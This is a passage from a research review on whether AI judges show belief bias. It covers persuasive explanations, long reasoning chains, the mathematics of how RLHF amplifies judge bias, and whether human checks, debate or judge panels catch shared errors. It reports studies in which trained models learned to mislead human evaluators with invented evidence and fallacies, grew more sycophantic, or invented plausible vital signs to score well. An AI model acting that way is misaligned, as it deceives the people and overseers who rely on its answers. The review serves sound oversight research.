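| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge | 77.25% | 71.46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as judge, thinking | 87.19% | 83.59% |
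| Gemini 3 Pro as judge | 86.11% | 83.91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as translator, with Prover9 | 98.80% | 95.22% |

The judges did worse than the translator, even though only the judges had a reference to work from. Some of their errors were the opposite of gap-filling. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected a valid step that combined three premises, apparently because the step was so compressed. The agreement rates mix both kinds of error, so we can't use them to measure how often judges fill gaps.

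Judges would have many chances to do so, because citing too few premises was among the most common errors in the proofs. The theorem prover is a strong remedy for these problems because every premise is listed and a translator can write it in logical notation. Most arguments in ordinary prose leave some premises unstated, which makes it harder to decide what counts as a gap.

### When a wrong answer comes with a plausible explanation

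Developers increasingly use AI judges for answers about images as well as text. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (October 2026), Cai, Wang and colleagues gave 14 such judges a set of images, each with a question about it and a candidate answer. The images included medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models report things that aren't there. The judges had no reference answer, and rated each candidate on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct".

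The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones. The researchers kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation that came with the answer. GPT-5.4 mini wrote the explanations, which were either plain justifications, the chains of thought that had produced the answers, or arguments that used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

| Average over 14 judges | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
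|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. Adding a plain justification lowered correct rejections by 12.7 percentage points, and adding a chain of thought lowered them by 13.8. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective, lowering them by 12.5 points. When a judge had called an unexplained answer "definitely incorrect", it still accepted that answer 36% to 39% of the time after a plausible explanation was added.

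Explanations also made judges reject fewer right answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly notice the change. Signal detection theory separates a judge's readiness to accept answers (the criterion, c) from its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d'). If we apply its formulas to the average rates, a plain justification moves c from about −0.46 to −0.84, while d' hardly changes, from about 0.54 to 0.61. Cai and colleagues calculated the values judge by judge and likewise found that the criterion moved towards acceptance, by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, with no clear change in d'.

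The explanation had to support the particular answer to have this effect. Text that could have accompanied any answer made judges very slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter, so the extra length alone can't explain the effect.

Knowing the right answer helped judges somewhat in rejecting wrong ones. Cai and colleagues paired 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong candidate answers. When the judges answered these questions themselves, they were right 93.2% of the time on average. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers when these came with no explanation and 77% when they came with a persuasive one.

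Two judges behaved differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers in the main set without an explanation and slightly more with one, and the explanation's content made little difference to its verdicts. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 28.1% without an explanation and between 34% and 39% with one, and it also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But explanations did mislead Luna on a separate set of questions about objects in photographs.

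The researchers tested five changes to the prompt on ten of the judges. The two that worked best were telling the judge to decide conservatively, which raised the rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone, and telling it to answer the question itself before judging, which raised it by 13%. The benefit depended heavily on the judge. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points, more than offsetting the damage, but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

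Cai and colleagues kept the conclusion the same and changed the reasoning offered for it. Their judges accepted conclusions because of the plausible explanations that came with them. This differs from belief bias, in which a judge accepts an argument because its conclusion is believable.

The two effects could reinforce each other. An explanation might make a conclusion more believable, and belief in the conclusion might then lead the judge to overlook a flaw in the explanation. This study can't show whether that happens, because the judges rated only the answers, not whether the explanations were valid.

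As with believable conclusions, comparing two answers would protect a judge only if the explanations were equally plausible. Presentation mattered here too. Explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the main experiment, but by 0.20 to 0.23 when the answer and explanation formed a single open-ended response, which is closer to what a preference judge normally reads.

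### Do long chains of reasoning help the judge?

Reasoning models often write thousands of words before they answer. Reading this reasoning gives a judge more to check, but may also impress it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared verdicts on the same answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. The study used ten judges and 500 questions from each of four data sets, two on general knowledge and two on mathematics.

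The table covers general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions. It shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted, calculated from the study's error figures, which are shares of all answers.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, no chain | Same answers, with chain | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, no chain | Same answers, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
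| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B's reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 catch errors in its answers, but misled Qwen3-8B when it was the judge. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model, wrote the reasoning, every judge in the table accepted most of the wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suggest that this reasoning looked well structured and highly plausible even when it led to a wrong answer. So a capable judge can use a weaker model's reasoning as evidence, but may still be misled by the reasoning of a model of similar ability.

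Some judges did better on mathematics. On a set of competition problems with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, GPT-4o accepted about 1% of the wrong answers without the chain and 9% with it. Qwen3-14B's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose from 34% to 87%.

The researchers also added four true but irrelevant statements to the reasoning chains, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. These statements can't affect whether an answer is right, yet when they were placed at the start of the chain, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24.4% to 1.0%. Placing them at the end lowered acceptance less. False statements often lowered it further, but adding more of them didn't always increase the effect. The judges were responding to how smoothly the reasoning read as well as to whether it supported the answer.

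Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to judges used in practice. The prompt told judges to say "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, so a judge that rejected an answer might have been unsure about it without believing it was wrong. The judges also had to give a verdict immediately, without reasoning first. A judge that worked through the question first might do better, as some did in the study of images, but the researchers tested no remedy.

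*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that phrases which imitate reflection, such as "wait, let me think", influenced the verdicts of judges that reason at length. In that study, specialised system prompts reduced judging biases by up to 19% on preference data and 14% on factual questions. Asking judges to reflect on their verdicts reduced them by up to 10% and 16% respectively. Worked examples reduced them by up to 27% on preference data but had inconsistent effects on factual questions. These are the best results for each method, so typical gains were probably smaller. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes confirmation bias even in judges that use tools to gather their own evidence.

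### Does a right answer hide bad reasoning?

In the studies of explanations and reasoning chains, judges had to decide whether an answer was right. A preference judge may also have to assess the quality of the reasoning. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) introduced CALM, a set of tests for twelve judge biases. One of these biases is "fallacy oversight", the tendency to ignore errors in reasoning when the final result is correct.

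The test starts with two answers that reach the correct result, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrites the clearer answer to include an error in its reasoning. For example, the flawed answer might say that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits, while the other says that it is greater because 0.8 is greater than 0.11. The judge should now prefer the other answer, but a judge that considers only the result has no reason to change its verdict.

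*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) ran this test with 500 pairs of answers. It focused mainly on typed decision models, which give a probability for each allowed option and write no text. For these models, the probability of choosing the broken answer fell by a median of 0.83. This large drop suggests that cheap judges that write no reasoning can detect this kind of error.

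The result is encouraging, but the test reveals almost nothing about the effect of belief. Both answers reach the same true conclusion, so a preference for believable conclusions favours neither, as in the forced-choice experiment with syllogisms. A judge could pass this test and still choose an invalid argument for a true conclusion over a valid argument for a false one. The errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, since GPT-4-Turbo inserted them on purpose.

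These models could detect errors in logic but were still susceptible to other influences. When the better of two answers was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The rewriting may also have made those answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole fall.

Lukassen and colleagues found that a model's own probabilities can partly predict which verdicts a cue will reverse. In most of the tests where a cue should have made no difference, cues reversed 30% of verdicts to which the model had given a probability below 0.6, and only 3% of those above 0.9. A developer could send the uncertain cases to a second judge. But emotional tone reversed even confident verdicts, as did a fake citation attached to the better answer. Belief might do the same, because a judge is likely to be most confident about conclusions it has strong reasons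 to believe.

### How close do these studies come to belief bias?

Each of the main studies leaves out at least one part of a direct test.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they kept the same | What it lacks as a test of belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped references | Whether the reference agreed with the judge's knowledge | The question and the two candidate answers | An argument to assess, beyond matching an answer to a reference |
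| Proofs with missing premises | The method of checking the proofs | The proofs | Any variation in how believable the conclusion is |
| Explanations for answers about images | The explanation | The image, the question and the answer | A verdict on whether the explanation is valid |
| Long reasoning chains | Whether the judge saw the chain, and how well the chain read | The question and the answer | Separate control of validity and believability |
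| Broken reasoning for a right answer | Whether one answer's reasoning contained an error | The final result, which was right in both answers | An unbelievable conclusion |

The swapped-reference study comes closest to testing this because it asks judges to apply a standard that conflicts with what they know, and some judges followed their knowledge instead. GPT-5 almost always followed the standard, so the problem may be small in stronger judges when the standard is explicit. The fallacy test varies the quality of the reasoning. Researchers could combine the two designs by writing sound and flawed arguments for both believable and unbelievable conclusions, then asking judges to compare only the reasoning.

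## How do biased labels change the model trained on them?

If a judge has belief bias, how much this matters depends on what training does with the labels. A search found no experiment that trains a model on belief-biased labels and measures the result. The closest work is a mathematical analysis of sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief) and experiments that trained models on rewards with other biases.

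### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the usual goal of raising the reward while paying a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If training finds the best possible solution, the probability of answer y to prompt x is

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

π_base is the starting model and r is the reward score. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. A higher β means a harder push towards high-scoring answers. (This β is the reciprocal of the one in the DPO formula.) Training of this kind only reweights answers that the starting model could already give. If one answer scores a point more than another, its odds against the other grow 2.7-fold at β = 1 and 20-fold at β = 3.

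Now let g be any bounded measure of behaviour, such as 1 for an answer that agrees with a false belief and 0 for any other answer. Theorem 1 in the analysis gives the exact change:

average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

A behaviour grows exactly when its covariance with the weight e^(βr), taken over the starting model's answers to the prompt, is positive. This means that answers showing the behaviour tend to have larger weights.

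Shapira and colleagues wrote about sycophancy, but the theorem covers any bounded function g, so g could also be 1 for an invalid argument with a believable conclusion. Applying the theorem to belief bias is an inference. The algebra still holds, but only experiments can show whether real judges' labels produce a reward that favours such arguments.

If a judge prefers an invalid argument for a believable conclusion to a valid argument for an unbelievable one 70% of the time, the invalid answer scores higher by ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 under the Bradley-Terry model. If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the covariance is 0.33 and Z is 1.67 at β = 1. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.20, so the share of invalid answers rises from 50% to 70%, which matches the judge's preference. At β = 3 the share reaches 93%, well above the judge's 70%.

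Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by sampling N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. For this best-of-N method, Shapira and colleagues prove that

average g after selection − average g before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Only the ranking matters, so a tiny advantage in reward can have the same effect as a large one. In the example, if every invalid answer scores 0.85 more than every valid one, the method returns an invalid answer whenever the sample contains one.

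| Invalid answers before | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 3 | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93% | 94% | over 99% |
| 10% | 21% | 59% | 34% | 81% |
| 1% | 2% | 11% | 4% | 15% |

The theory also implies that the shift nearly disappears when the starting model almost always gives the same answer, because training then has little probability on other answers to reweight. But the model has to be very consistent. In the bottom row, a model that reasons invalidly only 1% of the time on such a prompt would still do so 11% of the time after strong training.

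Average scores don't always predict the direction of the change, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose every valid answer scores 1, while 90% of invalid answers score 0 and the other 10% score 3, so invalid answers average only 0.3. If valid and invalid answers are equally common before training, weak training (β = 0.5) reduces the invalid share to 45%, but stronger training (β = 2) raises it to 85%. Nearly all of that 85% comes from the few invalid answers that the reward model overrates.

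### When does a biased judge produce a biased reward?

Shapira and colleagues connect labels with rewards using pairs in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. For each pair, they take the log-odds that the labeller prefers the answer showing it, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the labeller's choices exactly, and the data and the reward model's capacity are unlimited, this average equals the gap in mean reward between the two kinds of answer. A positive average then means that weak optimisation will increase the behaviour.

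Invalid answers can win most comparisons and still earn a lower reward on average, because a few that the judge almost always rejects can outweigh many that it slightly prefers. Suppose invalid answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning is −0.09, so the reward is slightly higher for valid answers.

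Real choices rarely fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a further theorem allows for some error in the fit. If all the relevant probabilities are between 10% and 90%, a labeller bias of 0.85 guarantees a biased reward as long as the fitted probabilities are off by less than about 7.6 percentage points on average.

One explanation Shapira and colleagues offer for why labellers favour agreement is that they prefer answers matching their own beliefs, including misconceptions they share with the user. This is close to belief bias. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. By analogy, a model that labels its own answers might be especially prone to it, since the same beliefs would shape both the answers and the labels. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for AI feedback because it could avoid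 human annotators' biases, but this argument doesn't hold for any bias the AI judge shares.

They also tested part of the theory on prompts in which the user suggests something false, such as that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made another model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts. However, these reward models learned from human comparisons, not AI labels. The two sets of answers also came from different instructions, so some of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging style.

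### Why random errors do less damage

Suppose a judge always recognises the valid answer, but a software fault flips 30% of its labels at random. The valid answer still wins 70% of comparisons and scores 0.85 higher than the invalid one. If the model initially gives valid and invalid answers equally often, training at β = 3 makes 93% of its answers valid. Random flips shrink the score gap, but reverse it only if they affect more than half the labels.

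Experiments broadly suggest that training tolerates moderate label error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models trained with 25% random label noise stayed close to those trained on clean labels. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of code generation, reported a peak test score of 0.892 when the checker wrongly passed 5% of bad programs and wrongly failed 5% of good ones. The peak was 0.869 with both error rates at 30%, and 0.781 with both at 50%, where a verdict carries no information. The checker with 30% errors therefore preserved most of the benefit over an uninformative one.

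In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random and systematic label errors by training a small model on human preference data with DPO and measuring how often it ranked the better answer first. With clean labels, it did so 63.3% of the time. Flipping 10% of labels at random lowered this to 62.3%, but flipping 10% in a way that favoured shorter answers lowered it to 51.7%, close to chance. With 30% of labels flipped, the figures were 58.5% for random errors and 54.3% for systematic ones. Systematic errors were worse at both rates, but oddly they did more damage at 10% than at 30%, so the exact numbers may not be very stable.

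Errors in real data are unevenly spread. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), labellers disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts. These are likely to include hard arguments.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers, concludes that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model being trained can find and reproduce it. For example, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested a checker that accepted wrong numerical answers near the right one, then a second that accepted only half that range, so that all its errors were on one side of the right answer. The second checker made fewer mistakes at the start of training but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model steadily in one direction.

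Belief bias would probably be easy to exploit in this way, because a model only has to argue for what most people already think.

### How overall accuracy hides the fault

A judge might label 1,000 pairs of answers, 50 of which are conflict items. If it is right on 98% of the other 950 pairs but only 30% of the conflict items, it labels 931 and 15 correctly, for an overall accuracy of 94.6%. Most developers would be happy with that accuracy, even though the labels would train the model to prefer the wrong answer on conflict items. If the judge's 54 errors had been spread randomly across all the pairs, only about three would have been on conflict items, and its labels would have favored the valid answer on about 95% of those items.

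A judge this biased would be weak. On Poddar and colleagues' conflict syllogisms, accuracy ranged from 35.2% for Llama 3.2 3B to more than 98% for the best models. If a judge were as accurate as the best models when comparing answers, the same amplification would favour valid reasoning.

The theorem applies to each prompt separately, so a judge with good average accuracy can still produce a reward that favours the wrong answer on some prompts. A judge with 70% accuracy on conflict items might pick the valid answer 70% of the time on every item, in which case the reward would favour validity throughout. Or it might always be right on 70% of the items and always wrong on the rest. The judge in Banerjee and colleagues' study agreed with its own majority verdict about nine times in ten, which suggests the second pattern is more realistic.

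### Labels don't record reasons

A preference label, as Gaebler and colleagues put it, shows "which response is preferred but not why". Suppose a reward model scores an answer by adding *a* points for valid reasoning and *b* points for a believable conclusion. Suppose also that in the 950 ordinary pairs, the better answer has both properties and the worse one has neither. The judge's 98% accuracy then fixes the total, *a* + *b* = ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89, but not how it is divided. The model would fit the labels equally well if all the points went to validity or all went to believability.

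Only the conflict items can determine a and b separately. The judge's 30% accuracy on them means that a − b = −0.85, so a is 1.52 and b is 2.37. This reward model gives weight to validity, but more to believability. When two answers reach the same conclusion, it prefers the valid argument 82% of the time, so it would score fairly well on a test like the one for fallacy oversight, where both answers reach the right result. It might even make the trained model's reasoning more valid overall, since answers that are both valid and believable score highest. But when a prompt forces a choice between validity and believability, the reward model usually prefers the believable but invalid answer.

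Without conflict items, where the intended quality and a correlated feature favour different answers, even a perfect judge's labels would not determine how much the model relies on each. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates the problem with the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right during training, so a program can learn to run right instead of to get the coin. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found the same kind of failure in rewards learned from preferences. On three benchmark tasks, the learned reward had high test accuracy but produced poor behaviour, even with large amounts of preference data.

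A reward model's accuracy on a general benchmark may not predict how well it will train a language model. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench2, whose prompts differed from those used in training, correlated negatively with the quality of the resulting language model.

Checking a sample of ordinary answers can also miss a judge's bias. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) gave a model trivia questions from users who believed a wrong answer. The model was wrong only 3.1% of the time. The researchers instructed a judge to reward agreement with the user, and calculated that optimising the model against this judge at β = 4 would raise the error rate to 37.7%. Correcting the judge's scores on 256 sampled answers left the error rate above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and so didn't expose the judge's mistake.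 The researchers then sampled from the answers the optimised model would give, with extra weight on its less likely ones. Half of these samples were wrong, and the same number of corrections brought the error rate down to 2.1%.

Researchers found a similar problem in an actual training run. A judge scored notes on doctor's appointments for completeness, and the researchers revised its rubric using eight typical notes that a stronger model had reviewed. After DPO training on the revised judge's preferences, the share of notes with three or more invented but plausible vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, while completeness scores also rose. The judge rewarded detail rather than believable conclusions, but the invented readings were hard to spot because nothing about them looked wrong, as with an invalid argument for a familiar conclusion.

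### Do real preference models pick up biases from their data?

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced five biases in preference models (length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) to training data. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared the models' choices with the majority vote of three people. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

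The researchers then examined 2,500 examples from the data used to train four of the models. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, the labels favoured that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they favoured it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten answers, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models were relying on features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

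A 54.4% preference is a small imbalance, and the correlations alone don't prove that it caused the models' taste for jargon, which could have come partly from pretraining. Retraining gives better evidence that the data affects the models' preferences. When the researchers added examples in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature, the average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell most for vagueness and jargon but rose slightly for structure and sycophancy.

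None of the five features is belief bias. They are mostly matters of style, which a model can detect without following an argument. Believability may be similar, since a model can often recognise a familiar claim without checking the reasons for it.

### Training on deliberately biased labels

Gaebler and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment, but they studied gender bias. Their models had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers changed the preference labels to favour the stereotyped choice with increasing probability, fitted reward models to those labels, and fine-tuned language models on the answers the reward models scored highest.

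With standard neural reward models, the more bias the researchers put into the labels, the more often the trained model made stereotyped recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. Rewards built from a written rubric passed on much less of the bias. If belief bias behaved the same way, biased labels about health arguments could affect how a model reasons about law or economics.

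The same study found that AI feedback can reward behavior its instructions discourage. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to rank answers according to Claude's constitution, which discourages sycophancy, but the reward fitted to those rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight. The result varied by judge, and the weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

Training on a fallible reward can also make bad arguments more persuasive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had a few minutes to decide whether each output was correct. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. For outputs that were wrong both before and after training, approval rose by 24 points for questions and 18 for programs.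 Some of the trained model's arguments used cherry-picked or invented evidence, and others contained subtle causal fallacies.

If an AI judge has belief bias, a model trained on its labels might learn to favour believable conclusions and to hide gaps in the arguments for them. An experiment could test this by training three copies of a model on the same pairs of arguments. One copy would get correct labels, one would get errors only on conflict items, where logic and believability disagree, and one would get the same number of errors at random. Testing all three on conflict items from new subjects would show whether the model learns the judge's bias and how far it spreads.

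### Could a penalty cancel the effect?

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the smallest sufficient penalty for a prompt is

λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀)}

where m₁ is the starting model's average of e^(βr) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is its average over the others. The result is the policy closest to the ordinary trained one that is no more sycophantic than the starting model. A penalty for each prompt would be impractical at scale, so they also describe a version with one penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief.

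In the worked example, λ is 0.85 for any value of β because it only cancels the invalid answer's advantage. The share of invalid answers would stay at 50%, so the correction would keep training from making the model worse but wouldn't improve it.

Shapira and colleagues did not test this correction in training, and it would be harder to use against belief bias. A program can detect sycophancy by comparing the answer with what the user said, but to detect an invalid argument for a believable conclusion, it has to recognise that the argument is invalid, which is the task the judge failed. A developer with a reliable test of validity could reward validity directly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also warns that penalising a single bias can push training towards another.

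### When would the harm be small or large?

The harm should be small if users rarely send conflict items. If these items make up 5% of prompts, and the share of invalid answers to them rises from 50% to 93%, the overall rate of invalid answers rises by about two percentage points. Keeping the model close to its starting point also limits the harm, provided it reasoned well to begin with.

Answers that a program can check are also fairly safe from biased labels, because a calculator or a set of software tests gives the same result however surprising the answer is. But checking only the final answer doesn't test the reasoning, so a model could still learn to reach correct answers through invalid steps.

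If the training pairs include hardly any arguments whose validity conflicts with the believability of their conclusions, the reward model can't learn from the labels to separate the two. The problem may go unnoticed until users ask questions that require the distinction. Repeated rounds of training could make it worse, because a model trained on biased labels may later judge the answers used to train the next model.

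The risk is greatest where people most need reasoning to correct their beliefs. A new finding may contradict what the judge learned from older text. Counterfactual questions, such as what would follow if a law or a physical constant were different, require conclusions that are false in the real world. Truths that surprise people are risky only if the judge also rates them as implausible. A model has probably read many times that among 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, so it should assess a valid argument for that conclusion fairly. It might not do so for an equally sound argument whose conclusion nobody has published yet.

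## Can human checks, debate or several judges catch the bias?

Developers usually check an AI judge by having people label some of the same pairs and counting how often the labels match. This catches mistakes that only the judge makes, but if people make the same mistake, the labels match and the mistake is counted as a success.

Suppose a person and an AI judge label the same 1,000 pairs, and each gets 800 right. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 40 pairs. If their beliefs mislead them on the same arguments, both might be wrong on 150.

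| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 750 |
| Only one right | 320 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 150 |
| Agreement | 68% | 90% |
| Share of agreed labels that are right | 94% | 83% |

The judge is equally accurate in both cases but agrees with the person far more often when it shares the person's errors. A more accurate judge could agree less often than one that shares those errors. If it got 950 pairs right and its errors were independent of the person's, the two would agree only 77% of the time, so a developer who chose judges by agreement would reject it.

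Shared errors seem most likely on conflict items. The students in the 1983 experiments got fewer than half of these right, so a majority vote among such people would often produce a wrong answer key. Lampinen and colleagues also found that models tended to struggle with the same syllogisms as people.

### Do people and models miss the same fallacies?

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the US to rate the logic of comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation or an appeal to tradition. The researchers told one group that the comments were written by a human, another by an AI, a third by a human with AI assistance, and a fourth by an AI with human assistance. They told a fifth group nothing about who wrote them. In fact, humans with AI assistance had written all the comments. Three models rated the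 same comments under the same labels.

The table shows average ratings for logical accuracy on a scale of 1 to 5. People rated comments without a fallacy about the same under every label, so the table uses their overall average for those comments.

| Rater | With a fallacy | Without a fallacy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, told "human" | 3.35 | 3.84 | 0.49 |
| People, told "human with AI assistance" | 3.37 | 3.84 | 0.47 |
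| People, told "AI with human assistance" | 2.59 | 3.84 | 1.25 |
| People, told "AI" | 2.53 | 3.84 | 1.31 |
| People, told nothing | 2.40 | 3.84 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.35 | 3.59 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 3.38 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.19 | 2.85 | 0.66 |

People rated fallacious comments almost a full point higher when they believed a human had led the writing. The two groups who believed this also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less carefully. The authorship labels made little difference to the models.

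Nahar and colleagues conclude that the models were generally stricter than people. But people who were told nothing about the source, or thought an AI had led the writing, separated good comments from bad ones at least as well as Gemini, the best of the three models. Developers could therefore avoid most of this problem by not telling human labellers who wrote an answer.

The researchers also suggest that people and models have complementary weaknesses. People were most lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, and models towards appeals to nature and tradition. However, this comparison uses average ratings for each type of fallacy, and a person and a model with different averages could still accept many of the same fallacious comments. Measuring how much their errors overlap would require counting the comments that both accepted. The study also used fairly neutral topics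 and didn't vary how believable the conclusions were, so it can't show whether belief misleads people and models on the same arguments.

### Does debate expose the flaw?

A judge might notice more if someone argued against each answer. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, in which two AI models defend opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. The method depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute. Debate could help with belief bias because people seldom look for counterexamples to conclusions they like, and an opponent has a reason to supply one. The judge would still have to see why the counterexample matters.

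Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric could sway people judging debates between AI models. The models argued over which of two suspects was guilty in four detective stories with known solutions. Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used a manipulation, 68 debates in total. The manipulations were anchoring on early information, extra length, fallacies and technical language. The side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect used them equally often.

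Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the manipulations moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four kinds of manipulation ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. For fallacies, the interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so the study doesn't show whether debate protects people from bad reasoning in particular.

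The researchers tested each manipulated debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one judge moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The average therefore covers only manipulations that had already worked on an AI judge, and ordinary rhetoric might have less effect. But training a debater to win over an AI judge would also select for whatever moves that judge. The study doesn't show whether people and AI judges have the same weaknesses, because people never saw the rejected versions.

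People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but each story was used with only one order. The comparison is therefore between two different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder. Everyone in the study read a debate, so we can't tell whether people would have done better or worse without one.

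Liu and colleagues cite earlier, more encouraging experiments from 2023 and 2024, in which debate helped judges who lacked expertise or information. The overall results are mixed, according to the review in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues. Many of the experiments used reading-comprehension questions, where the debaters had the full text and the judge saw only short quotations from it. In one of them, debates between skilled people helped the judges, but debates between GPT-4 models did not. In a later study with AI judges, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly when the judge had the same information as the debaters. This matters for belief bias because the judge of a syllogism already has every premise, so a debater can only offer a better way to reason about them.

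AI judges can also debate each other. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. When the small model Qwen3-4B debated the stronger GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 24 points between the first round and the final verdict, to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone, so the debate did no better than its stronger member. Part of the gain may also be an artefact of the software, which recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict and didn't log how often this happened.

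### Why do extra judges add so little?

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Real panels gain much less because their members tend to be wrong about the same items.

Yang and colleagues asked individual judges the same questions several times. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The correlation between errors in repeated votes, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. Predictions that assumed independent votes were typically off by about 8 percentage points, while those that allowed for the correlation were off by less than one. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent.

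A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ among k judges into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

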